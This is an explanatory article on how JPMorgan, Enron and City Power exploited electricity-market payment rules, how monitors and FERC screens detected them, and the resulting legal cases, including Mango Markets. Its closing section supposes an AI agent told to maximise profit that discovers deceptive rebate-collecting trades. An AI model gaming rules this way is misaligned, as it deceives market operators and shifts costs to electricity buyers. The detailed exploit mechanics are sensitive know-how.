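Between September 8, 2010 and March 10, 2011, the two Huntington Beach units earned $21.9 million in the market and cost $29.5 million to run. Another $34.6 million in bid cost recovery turned the loss into a profit of $27 million before rent. JPMorgan also used Strategy A at least some of the time on the four units that returned to it in January. CAISO (2011) linked about $57 million in bid cost recovery to the practice between August 2010 and February 2011. That was 43 percent of all bid cost recovery in those months, though a small sum in a $9 billion market.

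### Ramp limits and self-schedules

JPMorgan's other strategies relied on the fact that the software had to schedule power plants within their physical limits. A large steam unit can change its output only gradually, at a speed called its ramp rate. If such a unit is scheduled for high output at 3 p.m. and 6 p.m., the software may have to keep it above its minimum level in between, whatever the owner charges for those hours.

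In January 2011, JPMorgan applied this to two units at Alamitos, another of the AES plants. Every third hour, it submitted a self-schedule, which is an offer to run at any price. CAISO's software treated this as an offer to pay $825 per MWh, so it beat every ordinary bid. For the two hours in between, JPMorgan bid $73 to $98 per MWh. The units could not lower and raise their output fast enough for the software to avoid using them in those hours, so CAISO paid JPMorgan its bid. FERC calls this Strategy B.

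CAISO warned FERC in June 2011 that traders could use self-schedules in this way, but said it had not yet seen this happen. JPMorgan had used them this way five months earlier, though with bids well below the $1,000 cap that CAISO had in mind.

### Reserve awards that required expensive energy

From January to March 2011, JPMorgan used Strategy C, which combined a self-schedule with an ancillary service called "regulation down." A plant that provides this service lets CAISO reduce its output by remote control. The plant must already be running well above its minimum level, so the software also had to schedule the energy that would keep it there. JPMorgan offered the service at any price and the energy at $60 to $88 per MWh. Because the software accepted the self-schedule, it also scheduled the energy, and CAISO paid JPMorgan's bid price for it.

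In April 2011, JPMorgan used Strategy E to get a much higher price by making a promised reserve unavailable. It offered ancillary services for just $1 in the day-ahead market, and the software accepted the offer. For the same hours, it offered energy at $999 in real time, so the software cut the plants to their minimum level, where they could no longer provide the reserve that CAISO had bought. CAISO's operators then had to order the plants back up manually, and the tariff entitled JPMorgan to its $999 bid price for the additional energy.

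CAISO illustrates the problem with a unit that can increase its output by 1.67 MW a minute from its minimum of 25 MW, but by 6 MW a minute once it reaches 125 MW. Reserves had to be available within ten minutes, so the unit could supply about 17 MW of reserve at its minimum and 60 MW at 125 MW. The day-ahead software used only the faster rate, so it could buy 60 MW of reserve from the unit while it was scheduled to run at 25 MW. To get the full reserve, an operator had to buy another 100 MW of energy for almost $100,000 an hour.

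On five days in April, CAISO paid almost $5.3 million for manual orders at prices close to $1,000 per MWh. About $3.6 million of this was for plants whose reserves would otherwise have been unavailable. CAISO could avoid these prices by buying replacement reserves shortly before delivery, but its rules set those reserves aside for contingencies such as a sudden plant failure. This reduced the flexible capacity available to operators at other times, so they sometimes ordered idle plants to start to make sure they had enough.

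CAISO designed its 2009 market to stop sellers from buying back their reserves, the practice behind Enron's Get Shorty trades. JPMorgan instead bought back the energy that a plant had to produce to provide those reserves.

### Midnight

The day-ahead software planned one day at a time, so it fixed Monday's schedule before it received Tuesday's bids. In Strategy D, JPMorgan exploited this gap by bidding −$30 for the last hours of one day, and the software scheduled its plant at high output. JPMorgan then bid $999 for the hours between midnight and 2 a.m. The software would otherwise have cut the plant to its minimum output at midnight, but the plant could not ramp down that quickly. CAISO had to schedule the energy the plant would produce on the way down, and paid $999 per MWh for it when the market price was about $12.

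In CAISO's worked example, a 300 MW plant can reduce its output only to 125 MW in the first hour after midnight. That is 100 MW above its 25 MW minimum, so CAISO has to schedule an extra 100 MWh at the owner's bid of $1,000 per MWh, which adds $100,000 to the plant's stated cost. The software excludes this amount when it decides whether to run the plant for the rest of the day, because the plant has to slow down either way.

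The payment also depended on the share-delivered formula, but to collect it for the midnight hour, JPMorgan needed the plant to be running at its schedule, with a share of one. For most of the rest of the day, it still wanted the plant at its minimum, with a share of zero. It could do both by bidding low in real time for the two hours before midnight, so that the plant was at high output when the day ended.

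The example also shows how the strategies supported each other. After CAISO closed the main gap in the revenue calculation in March, the old pattern of negative bids brought the example plant only $24,417 a day in bid cost recovery. Its total income was just under $40,000, against costs of about $43,000, so the negative bids alone lost money. But they kept the plant running and in position for the midnight hour, which raised bid cost recovery to more than $114,000.

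From April 1 to June 18, 2011, JPMorgan received about $17 million at market prices, $6 million from manual orders and $26 million in bid cost recovery. It spent about $29 million on gas and other operating costs. It therefore earned roughly $20 million before rent, whereas it would have lost $12 million at market prices alone.

### Minimum run times and manual orders

From July 2011 to February 2012, JPMorgan based its bids on its costs while it considered alternatives. It then used four more strategies, two of which involved minimum run times. An owner could tell CAISO that a unit, once on, had to stay on for a certain period. For some of JPMorgan's units, that period was 24 hours.

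For these units, JPMorgan bid −$30 for the three hours before midnight and high prices for the next day. Once the software had selected a unit for those three hours, it had to keep it on for another 21. The high bids kept the unit at its minimum output, where CAISO paid twice the estimated running cost. In a second version, JPMorgan self-scheduled a unit from 11 p.m. to midnight and bid high for the first 23 hours of the same day. The software often started the unit 23 hours early so that it could run in the last hour. With running costs like those at Huntington Beach, JPMorgan would receive about $94,000 more than it spent over those 23 hours.

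The other two strategies depended on manual orders from CAISO's operators. In one, JPMorgan waited for CAISO to give notice that it would order a unit to run, then raised that unit's bid from less than $50 to $1,000 while the tariff still allowed changes. In the other, it bid a unit at $250 or more in the day-ahead market and $1,000 in real time, so that the software would normally not select it. If the operators needed the unit anyway, CAISO had to pay $1,000.

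### How the traders learned

JPMorgan accepted in the settlement that its traders knew what happened under the payment formula when the share delivered fell to zero, and that its bids took this into account. But the traders could not learn from the manual how the software would respond to a particular set of bids on a particular day, so they also had to experiment.

Every day, CAISO told JPMorgan which units the software had selected, how much they had sold and at what price. The traders could change a bid, read the next report and try again. FERC's staff concluded that these tests allowed JPMorgan to predict most of its awards.

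JPMorgan disputed this. In the Los Angeles Times' *Manipulation of California energy market gives consumers a jolt*, a spokeswoman argued that the traders had "no way of knowing" whether CAISO would accept a bid, because other companies' bids were secret, and said JPMorgan was always ready to supply the power it offered. The secrecy did make Strategy A somewhat risky, because that strategy depended on the real-time price. It mattered much less at midnight, when a plant's own ramp rate determined how much energy CAISO had to buy.

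The bids from the spring of 2011 show the traders learning. In March, after CAISO asked FERC to change the revenue rule, the traders stopped using negative bids for about ten days. They resumed on April 1 and at first earned little extra. In mid-April, the midnight payments began to appear in CAISO's data. The payments peaked on May 31, and in June CAISO reported that the traders had refined the strategy to profit more consistently.

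In February 2011, JPMorgan tried alternating high and low bids at its plant in Michigan, but the market operator there blocked the top-ups and the bank lost $139,000. FERC's account records this version on only one day.

JPMorgan began ten of the 12 strategies while FERC's staff were already investigating. The other two began in September and October 2010, so the investigation must have started by January 2011. The bank may not have known about it then, but by March 14 Blythe Masters, who ran its global commodities business, was asking why California officials were making inquiries. Francis Dunleavy, the head of the trading team, replied that he would deal with it but that "it may not be pretty", according to The Japan Times' *JPMorgan to settle market rigging case* (2013). Seven strategies began after that exchange.

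Potential profits gave JPMorgan one reason to continue. In October 2010, a month after Strategy A began, the trading team sent Masters and others a spreadsheet with what it called a "blue sky" estimate. If the plants continued to win similar payments, they could earn between $1.5 billion and $2.0 billion by 2018, after rent and operating costs. With no revenue, JPMorgan would still owe more than $1.5 billion in rent and other fixed costs. The estimate shows that the team could imagine a new source of income lasting eight years, though CAISO closed the original gap after less than seven months. The spreadsheet did not describe the bidding strategy, so it does not show how much its recipients understood.

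### Losing money in the market to earn it outside

Most of the strategies used bids that lost money at market prices but triggered a larger payment outside the auction. Each bid on its own was within the tariff's limits. CAISO accepted that neither stating high minimum-level costs nor submitting negative energy bids was a problem in itself. For example, a plant that is expensive to stop and restart may sensibly pay to keep running through an hour of very low prices.

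Bid cost recovery exists to cover the losses that plants the grid needs make at market prices, so such a loss is not enough to identify an exploit. The software would have chosen a needed plant even if its owner had bid the true costs. JPMorgan's plants were usually too expensive to be chosen at their true costs, but its bids caused the software to select them anyway. FERC's staff found that these bids also displaced other plants and changed market prices.

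In the two strategies based on manual orders, JPMorgan priced its plants out of the normal market rather than making them look cheap. It gave up ordinary sales in the hope that CAISO would need a particular plant and have to pay $1,000. In doing so, JPMorgan was also exercising market power.

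## How did market monitors find the exploits?

CAISO began its systematic search for Enron's trades after Enron memos describing them came out in May 2002. Its analysts took the trades one at a time, worked out what each would look like in CAISO's records, and sent FERC the results that October. They already knew about some of the trades. CAISO had banned cancelled exports in 2000, and its staff had debated circular schedules before anyone outside Enron saw the memos. The monitors had no similar memos from JPMorgan, so they had to start from the payments.

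### Testing the trading records

CAISO looked for circular schedules such as Death Star by matching each company's imports with its exports by size. This method missed loops split between two companies. A single trader could also avoid a match by importing 50 MW on each of two lines and exporting 100 MW on a third.

The analysts then tried to use tags, the forms on which traders record a delivery's route across several grids, to find out whether the matched schedules had a real power plant at one end and a real customer at the other. In many of the cases they sampled, perhaps most, the tag was missing or contained too little information. The tags for 2000 and 2001 existed only on paper. About $1.9 million of Enron's $2.8 million in matches came from power that entered and left through the Southwest, a route the memos did not describe. CAISO could not tell how much of it was genuine.

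For Load Shift, CAISO checked whether Enron had caused the congestion it profited from through its transmission rights by testing whether Enron was "pivotal". Suppose a line can carry 3,000 MW and traders have scheduled 3,200 MW. A company responsible for 300 MW of that flow is pivotal, because the line would not be overloaded without it, but a company responsible for 150 MW is not. Path 26 was congested from north to south for 998 hours, and in 879 of them it would have been overloaded even if Enron had scheduled nothing. Enron could have been pivotal in the other 119 hours, which include the 21 that matched the memos.

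This test does not detect a company that makes existing congestion more expensive. To estimate that effect, CAISO compared the flow Enron had scheduled with the smallest flow that would have served its actual customers. It treated the difference as invented and multiplied it by the effect of each extra megawatt on the congestion price. Enron's invented demand added to the flow in 571 hours, while in the other hours Enron had scheduled enough supply in the south to offset it. CAISO's software had not stored the bids that set the congestion price, so the analysts estimated the price effect from simulations. They tried four methods, and the highest estimate was more than twice the lowest.

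For reserve buy-backs, the analysts compared gains with losses. A trader who sells in one auction and buys back in the next is betting that the price will fall, and should sometimes lose. Together, the companies gained $62.7 million and lost $3.1 million, or about $20 for every dollar lost. CAISO concluded that the traders were highly successful at predicting when the later price would be lower.

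But a company with real reserves would have had the same record if the later price was usually lower. Enron gained about $21 for each dollar it lost, while the Modesto Irrigation District gained $40 and Avista $80. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower, lost slightly more than it gained. The comparison is good evidence that the price difference was predictable, which is a flaw in the market, but it doesn't show which sellers had no reserves.

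A better test is to compare the service a company promised with the service it delivered, but this works only for reserves that the grid operator, CAISO, calls on. In July 2000, CAISO called on about a fifth of the reserve capacity it had awarded to Enron, and in October it called on less than 3 percent. For reserves that Enron bought back before CAISO called on them, CAISO could only add up all the buy-backs, honest or not.

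To find schedules on closed lines, the analysts looked for lines where the final schedules in the two directions almost exactly cancelled out. They used this method because CAISO had no historical record of the line capacities its software had used.

### Where did the profit come from?

JPMorgan's strategies were easier to trace because CAISO itself made the unusual payments and knew who received them. The useful test was to separate what a plant earned at market prices from what it received outside the auction. FERC gives totals for the two Huntington Beach units under Strategy A, the negative bids that made expensive plants look cheap:

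market revenue − running costs = $21.9 million − $29.5 million = −$7.6 million

A guarantee that covered only losses would have paid JPMorgan $7.6 million and left it with no profit. Bid cost recovery paid $34.6 million, so all of the profit came from outside the auction. JPMorgan's executives had seen a similar calculation in January 2011, when employees gave Blythe Masters, the head of its commodities business, a presentation covering the previous September to December. The two plants had earned $14 million in the market, cost $17.7 million to run, and received $24 million in bid cost recovery. The presentation described this as the result of a successful "asset optimization strategy".

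The test can also flag a plant whose owner has not tricked the software into choosing it, because the tariff let owners state up to twice their estimated costs. Suppose the grid needs a plant like Huntington Beach 3 at its minimum output for an hour when the market price is $33. The plant costs about $4,100 to run and earns $3,003, so it loses about $1,100 at market prices. CAISO then pays another $5,196 to bring the plant's income up to its stated cost of $8,199. That payment is also more than four times the loss.

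A monitor therefore also has to work out whether the software would have chosen the plant if its owner had bid the real costs. At Huntington Beach, the earlier record helped because CAISO had rarely used the two units in the eight months before Strategy A. Their income rose sharply when the bids changed.

The test also misses exploits that make money at market prices. Enron received the ordinary real-time price for its Fat Boy power, and it hoped to profit from Load Shift through its transmission rights. To detect a trade like Load Shift, a monitor has to check whether a company's loss in one place raises the value of anything else it owns.

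### What JPMorgan told the monitor

In March and April 2011, CAISO's market monitor phoned JPMorgan to ask about its bids. The traders said they wanted CAISO to select the units and wanted to respond to the real-time market. They did not mention bid cost recovery or the formula for the share delivered, which together produced the profit.

The monitor also asked why JPMorgan was bidding −$30 instead of submitting self-schedules, which would have been safer for an owner who only wanted its plant to run. JPMorgan replied that it could not know what a self-schedule would earn and that the payment might be too low. But it had used self-schedules in two other strategies between January and March. It also did not mention that a self-scheduled unit could not receive bid cost recovery.

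In late March, the monitor requested the spreadsheets or other tools that JPMorgan used to judge whether the units were profitable, and it asked again in May. On June 13, JPMorgan sent accounting reports that the trading team did not use. Its real-time desk kept daily profit estimates, which a member of the trading team occasionally consulted. The monitor did not receive these estimates until October 18, almost seven months after its first request.

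CAISO fined JPMorgan $486,000 in February 2012 for producing these documents late. Under Strategy A, the two Huntington Beach units had averaged about $188,000 a day in bid cost recovery, so the fine equaled less than three days of those payments.

The delay did not stop CAISO from asking FERC to change the payment formula on March 25, when its requests for documents had barely begun. CAISO could identify the flaw from its own records of bids, output and payments. JPMorgan's documents were more useful for establishing what the traders knew.

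### The Michigan bid

JPMorgan also controlled Kinder Jackson, a 545 MW gas plant in Michigan. On Friday, October 29, 2010, it sent bids for the next three days to MISO, the market operator for much of the Midwest. JPMorgan stated in the bids that the plant had to run for at least four hours once it started. It also bid very low prices for the end of each day.

On Saturday afternoon, the traders learned that MISO had selected the plant for the last four hours of Sunday. They then changed Monday's bid:

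| Part of the bid | Friday's version | Saturday's version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum run time | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Energy price for Monday's first 14 hours | $80 per MWh | $1,000 per MWh |
| Fixed cost of running | −$10,000 | $10,000 |

MISO had already committed to the four hours on Sunday. Its software would have kept the plant on for another 16 hours to meet the new minimum run time, and MISO would have paid $1,000 per MWh for 14 of them. JPMorgan would have received about $2.5 million in make-whole payments and spent $123,000 on gas. A MISO operator stopped this manually.

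Someone who compared the two bids could have seen the problem without knowing JPMorgan's intentions. A plant's design doesn't change overnight, so its minimum run time should not jump from four hours to 20. No single bid in Strategy A looked wrong, because the prices were within the tariff's limits and the plants could physically do what the bids described. The exploit depended on how several bids worked together with a payment formula, so an operator checking them one by one had much less reason to intervene.

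### FERC's surveillance unit

FERC set up its Division of Analytics and Surveillance in 2012, and the division now has much of the information that CAISO's analysts lacked ten years before that. According to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025), six market operators send the division about 39 gigabytes of data a day, including bids and market results. The division also gets access to about 4,800 new electronic tags a day, so it can follow power between markets.

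FERC staff told the commission in a February 2026 presentation that market operators usually deliver their data within a week. But FERC can see trades at major western hubs, and some traders' financial positions, the next day.

Analysts use automatic tests, called screens, to flag trading that needs a closer look. Some screens detect circular schedules, and others find unusually large payments outside the market. Some look for odd changes in bid details other than price, which would include the sudden change in Kinder Jackson's run time. Others compare a company's money-losing trades with its other positions to help analysts look for schemes like Load Shift.

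The following figures cover only electricity, for fiscal years ending in September. The 2024 figures come from FERC's *2024 Report on Enforcement* (2024).

| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Screens run each month (including dashboards in 2025) | 101 | 160 |
| Screen alerts | 619,416 | No longer counted |
| Documented reviews | Not reported | 1,920 |
| Inquiries, which may involve contacting the company | 47 | 36 |
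| Referrals for investigation | 7 | 10 |

In 2024, there were about 88,000 alerts for every referral. Analysts can explain most alerts by ordinary market conditions without contacting anyone. In 2025, the unit moved from fixed thresholds toward dashboards that analysts can adjust, which should make it easier to explore unfamiliar patterns. It also stopped counting alerts, so outsiders can no longer see how many the staff dismiss. Neither year's figures show how many exploits the screens miss.

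Some false alarms look like real exploits. In one inquiry, a gas plant had received more in make-whole payments in one month than any other generator in its market. Its owner had priced part of the output at nearly twice the cost on file with the market operator. JPMorgan's bids at Huntington Beach had the same two features. But when FERC's analysts phoned the owner, they found it was bidding close to its real costs and had not updated the figure on file.

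Another company was placing virtual bids that could raise prices at two hubs where it held a much larger financial position. The pattern had continued for a long time, and every trade in the month under review favored the larger position. The analysts needed to call the company and see its private data before they accepted that the trades were a hedge linked to contracts for power from real plants.

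Market monitors remain the main source of FERC's investigations. They sent FERC 22 referrals in 2025, and 16 of these led to investigations that year, out of the 24 that FERC opened. Comparing these referrals with FERC's own alerts would be unfair, because a monitor makes a referral at the end of its analysis. The monitor has to name the suspected company and the rule it may have broken, and describe the conduct and its effect on the market. The monitor also knows one market's rules in detail, whereas FERC's unit has to understand six different databases.

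Many of the referrals concern a simple failure to deliver what a company promised. In one, the owner of a plant in the PJM market, which covers much of the eastern United States, kept power for its own cryptocurrency mining when it should have offered the plant's full available capacity. The owner admitted the violation and paid about $1.4 million in penalties and returned profits.

Investigations often end without a penalty. In 2025, FERC closed 17 with no further action and settled 11. One of the closed cases began when FERC's surveillance unit suspected a company of using virtual sales to lower day-ahead prices and so benefit a larger position. Investigators took sworn testimony and analyzed the trades, but decided manipulation would be difficult to prove. In another case, a wind farm's inflated bids turned out to be a mistake.

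### How long the exploits ran

The table compares the first known use of several exploits with an early official response. For the JPMorgan strategies, the response is the operator's request for a rule change.

| Exploit | First known use | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled exports | June 14, 2000 | CAISO banned them on July 21, 2000 | 37 days |
| Circular schedules | 1998 | CAISO estimated their scale in October 2002 | About four years |
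| Reserve buy-backs | 1999 | CAISO estimated their scale in October 2002 | About three years |
| JPMorgan's negative bids in California | September 8, 2010 | CAISO's request on March 25, 2011 | 198 days |
| JPMorgan's midnight bids in California | April 2011 | CAISO's request in June 2011 | About two months |
| JPMorgan's low day-ahead bids in the Midwest | Late April 2011 | MISO's request in May 2011 | Less than six weeks |

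Some of these dates are uncertain. Duke may have used cancelled exports on May 27, 2000, which would add 18 days. CAISO's staff were discussing circular schedules before 2002, so the four years measure how long it took to estimate the problem's size. The first warning about JPMorgan's negative bids came earlier than the table suggests, since FERC's staff were already investigating the company by January 2011. The table also leaves out exploits that nobody has found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

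Still, the market operators could see much more of JPMorgan's scheme than of Enron's. CAISO could not see part of Enron's trading because Enron used partners and lines outside California. JPMorgan collected most of its money directly from the market operators, in payments they could list by recipient. By February 2011, its bidding accounted for a large enough share of bid cost recovery to stand out in the monthly totals. A trader who took a smaller share might have gone undetected for longer.

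Exploits sometimes persisted after the market operator understood them. CAISO understood the flaw behind Wheel-Out in 1999, but payments for schedules on closed lines continued until at least 2002.

The Enron memos gave investigators a list of trades to look for, but investigators got the memos only after the crisis was over. In the JPMorgan case, referrals from the market monitors in California and the Midwest led FERC to order a formal investigation in August 2011. No self-reports were involved. Companies do report themselves to FERC, which closed 163 such reports without further action in 2025, according to its annual summary. But a company has little reason to report a profitable strategy that it hopes to continue.

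JPMorgan's compliance staff noticed problems at the time. In an October 29, 2010 email, they wrote that a 20-hour minimum run time for Kinder Jackson was inconsistent with the plant's design and violated MISO's tariff. An internal compliance memo later warned that the low day-ahead bids in the Midwest "may not be compensatory without unnecessary uplift payments", meaning they might lose money without make-whole payments. FERC found that JPMorgan's conduct continued for more than 350 days and that the company did not report it.

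## Is it illegal to profit from a flaw in the rules?

JPMorgan's compliance staff could point to a specific tariff provision when they objected to the 20-hour run time in Michigan. Most of the bank's other bids stayed within the tariffs' limits, but FERC's staff concluded that all 12 strategies were illegal under a general ban on manipulation that FERC introduced in 2006, after the California crisis. Under the ban, traders may profit from a badly written rule as long as they don't use deception to do so, but it is not obvious what counts as deceiving an automated auction.

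### From gaming clauses to a general ban

During the crisis, FERC could enforce the anti-gaming clauses in a market's tariff, order companies to give up unjust profits (disgorgement), and take away their right to sell at market prices. Disgorgement alone is a weak deterrent, because a trader only has to return the money if caught and otherwise keeps it.

Enron and other companies argued that the tariff should have spelled out the conduct it prohibited. FERC rejected this argument in 2004. When it later settled with JPMorgan, FERC recalled its reply that no regulator could foresee every kind of misconduct, and that one restricted to a list of prohibited conduct could only pursue "last year's misconduct".

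In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress banned manipulation of wholesale electricity markets and let FERC fine companies up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC followed in January 2006 with Order No. 670, which contains its Anti-Manipulation Rule. The rule closely follows Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. FERC has to prove three things:

1. The trader used a fraudulent scheme, made a false statement about something important, left out something important that it had a duty to disclose, or did something else that would deceive others.
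2. The trader had the required state of mind, which lawyers call scienter.
3. The conduct had a connection with a purchase or sale of electricity or transmission that FERC regulates.

Scienter covers intentional, knowing and reckless conduct, but not ordinary carelessness. An employee who types a minimum run time of 20 hours instead of two by mistake lacks scienter, but one who enters 20 hours so that the software has to keep an expensive plant running acts intentionally. A company might be reckless if it ignored obvious signs that its bids were misleading the market operator.

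Order No. 670 also defined fraud to include any action taken for the purpose of "impairing, obstructing or defeating a well-functioning market", which could cover almost any exploit. In *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. City Power Marketing, LLC et al* (Bates, 2016), a federal judge in Washington held that FERC could not define fraud that broadly. Congress had tied the ban to securities law, which requires deception, so FERC's rule must require it too.

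### What JPMorgan paid

In July 2013, JPMorgan's trading subsidiary agreed to pay a civil penalty of $285 million and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits, of which $124 million went to electricity customers in California and $1 million to customers in the Midwest. The subsidiary also dropped its claims to further payments from CAISO and accepted an outside review of its power trading policies. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether its bids were deceptive.

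The $410 million total was a little over three times the alleged profit of $125 million. A trader who cared only about money would expect to lose from such a scheme if the chance of having to pay was above 125 ÷ 410, or about 30 percent. With disgorgement alone, the trader would break even at worst.

FERC's staff argued that JPMorgan designed its bids to lose money at market prices and knew that the market operators got nothing extra for the inflated payments. The operators meant those payments for sellers trying in good faith to make money in the market. But a bid is not a statement about costs, and JPMorgan had to honor the prices it submitted, so the staff's case depended more on the purpose of the bids than on anything false in them.

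FERC punished JPMorgan separately for misleading statements about the investigation, as FERC's *Order Suspending Market-Based Rate Authority* (2012) explains. The statements concerned the documents that CAISO's market monitor had struggled to obtain. Although the monitor normally has to stop investigating after a referral, FERC or its staff can expressly direct it to continue. On June 24 and July 28, 2011, FERC's staff emailed JPMorgan's outside lawyers to confirm that they had directed the monitor to continue. The lawyers thanked the staff in reply to both emails.

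In 2012, JPMorgan challenged CAISO's $486,000 fine for late documents. It told FERC that nobody had informed it of any direction to provide them, and that it had reasonably believed its answers to the monitor were voluntary. When FERC's staff produced emails giving that direction, JPMorgan acknowledged a "factual error" and said that the lawyers who received the emails had not remembered them. The staff responded that JPMorgan itself had received copies before it challenged the fine.

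FERC requires sellers to give accurate information to regulators, market operators and monitors. A company that makes a misleading statement can defend itself by showing that it took proper care to prevent the error. JPMorgan argued that it had, because three law firms had reviewed its appeal. FERC disagreed and suspended the company's right to sell at market rates for six months from April 1, 2013. This case was much easier to bring than a manipulation case, because FERC did not have to show that any bid was fraudulent.

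### City Power and the rebate trades

In a case about financial trading in PJM, the eastern US market, a court did consider whether accurate bids can be deceptive. City Power, a small trading firm, bet on how the price difference between two places would change between the day-ahead and real-time markets. Suppose the price at B is $30 per MWh above the price at A in the day-ahead market, and $45 above it in real time. A trader with a 100 MW position from A to B for one hour pays $3,000 and receives $4,500, for a profit of $1,500. If the price difference shrinks, the trader loses money. PJM allowed this trading because accurate predictions help bring day-ahead and real-time prices closer together.

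PJM's prices also included a charge for energy lost as heat in the wires. The charge brought in more money than the losses cost, so PJM distributed the surplus. Traders could get a share if they paid to reserve transmission for their positions, and at busy times this rebate could be larger than all the costs of the trade.

In July 2010, City Power began taking positions from point A to point B and from B to A at the same time, so a gain on one cancelled an equal loss on the other. If the pair cost $200 and brought $300 in rebates, the firm made $100 however prices moved. Its founder, Stephen Tsingas, worked out the method after noticing that other traders were reserving unusually large amounts of transmission.

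City Power earned $455,730 from these pairs and another $106,401 from trading between two points that always had the same price. Jurco worried that the second method would be "great ammo" for the market monitor, and the firm stopped using it in mid-July. It then traded between two points with slightly different prices. It gained $100,642 from price changes but paid about $532,000 in costs. Rebates of about $1.15 million turned the loss into a profit of $716,227. FERC alleged that City Power picked these points because small price movements would make the trades look like ordinary arbitrage.

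In 2015, FERC ordered City Power to give up about $1.2 million and assessed $15 million in penalties, including $1 million against Tsingas personally. The firm did not pay, so FERC took it to court.

City Power argued that it had hidden nothing, because each bid gave the correct places, prices and volumes, which was enough for PJM to see that the trades cancelled out. Bates replied that PJM received roughly 600 such bids a day through an automated platform, which accepted any correctly formatted bid. City Power could predict that nobody would analyze its trades, and it kept them small to "stay below the radar". Bates compared the trades to a counterfeit banknote with "NOT REAL!" written in tiny letters in the corner.

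His reasoning relied on a principle from securities law that the same trade can be honest or deceptive depending on its purpose. For example, an investor may legally buy shares just before the market closes because they look cheap, but not to push up the closing price. PJM and its traders understood that City Power's type of trade was for predicting price differences. FERC alleged that City Power had designed its trades so that they could not serve that purpose.

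Bates was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so he assumed that FERC's allegations were true. The parties settled in 2017 without a trial. Bates's reasoning would probably have helped FERC against JPMorgan, whose negative bids were accurate in form but served a hidden purpose. JPMorgan would have had a somewhat better defense than the defendants in Bates's case, because its plants supplied real electricity. Enron's Fat Boy trades would have been harder to prosecute under Bates's reasoning, because CAISO's staff knew that companies were scheduling invented demand.

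### Fair notice and the rule-writer's mistakes

JPMorgan's bids show why FERC wanted a general ban. CAISO and MISO asked FERC for rule changes five times in 2011 and 2012 in response to that one company, and FERC approved every request. To cover the midnight bids, a list of banned acts would have had to include them before anyone had thought of them. A federal appeals court recognized this problem in 1971, long before electricity markets existed, when it wrote that methods of manipulation "are limited only by the ingenuity of man".

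But traders also need to know what they may not do. The US Constitution requires the government to give fair notice before it penalizes someone, and City Power argued that it had received none. FERC had worried in 2008 that financial traders might trade just to collect rebates, but that October it extended the rebates to traders who paid for transmission. City Power therefore claimed that FERC had predicted its strategy and never called it fraud.

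Bates accepted that FERC had created a bad incentive, but he found that FERC had thought the transmission charge would prevent the problem and had clearly objected to trading only for the rebate. The ban on fraud was also sufficient notice by itself, since a reasonable person would have recognized that it was fraudulent to use sham trades to collect money "for doing nothing", in Tsingas's words.

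The traders' messages are less clear about what they believed. Jurco called the idea "dirty dirty", then added "but legal I guess", and Tsingas later said it felt "sleazy", but people can be uncomfortable with a trade they believe is legal. Bates did not need to decide what the traders believed, because his test for fair notice was what City Power should have known.

There is a good case that whoever writes a faulty rule should pay for it, because they can fix it. A trader who can keep the profits also has a reason to reveal the flaw by using it. But in electricity markets, the rule-writer does not bear the cost. PJM was distributing money that would otherwise have gone to other market participants, and CAISO passes the cost of its top-up payments on to electricity buyers. If traders had been allowed to keep the money, these people would have paid for mistakes they did not make and could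 not correct.

Fair notice is a stronger objection when a trade has two purposes. Suppose a trader expects to earn $50 from a price change and $100 from a rebate, and the trade costs $120. The prediction is genuine, but without the rebate the trader would expect to lose $70. Bates did not have to decide such a case, since City Power had removed nearly all the price risk. His opinion gives traders with mixed motives little guidance on how much of the profit has to come from the market.

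### Mango Markets: no written rules to break

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency platform whose software automatically let users borrow against their holdings. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself in contracts tied to the platform's token, MNGO, and pushed up the token's price on other exchanges. This raised the value of the contracts, and the software let him borrow about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency against them. He called it a "successful and legal trading strategy", but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

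Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on May 23, 2025. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he made false representations to Mango Markets. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. The government then had to decide whether to retry him on those charges, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted.

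DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes the judge's reasoning on wire fraud. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. Prosecutors said that Eisenberg gave a false impression of his collateral's value by pressing the "borrow" button. The judge answered that the platform had measured that value itself, so Eisenberg had made no false statement.

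City Power had also given an automated system accurate data. Bates thought this could still be deceptive because traders and the market operator shared an understanding of what the trades were for. Subramanian found no such understanding at Mango Markets. The decisions also answered different legal questions. Bates was hearing a civil case and assumed FERC's allegations were true, while Subramanian was reviewing the evidence from a criminal trial.

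The acquittal does not mean that anything a platform's code allows is legal. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the court judged Eisenberg's alleged manipulation of the token on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market, not by the platform's standards.

Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal. In a brief filed on December 22, 2025, they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also cited Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. The guide seems to be their best argument, because it could supply the shared understanding that the judge found missing. They added that the software was no different in principle from a bank's loan-approval program. They also said that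 people controlled the software and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

### When an AI agent devises the strategy

FERC's rule applies to "any person or form of organization". An AI agent is neither, so FERC would have to pursue the company that used it or the people responsible for it. Bates agreed with three other courts that individuals such as Tsingas can be liable, but he did so by deferring to FERC's reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a court would now have to interpret the law for itself.

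A company that tells an agent to collect rebates without taking price risk has the same intention as Tsingas. The case is harder to prove if the company asks only for the highest profit and the agent discovers the paired trades. The trades could be evidence that there was no economic purpose. In City Power's case, both halves of the pair went through 99 percent of the time. But FERC would still have to prove that someone at the company intended the deception, knew about it or recklessly ignored it.

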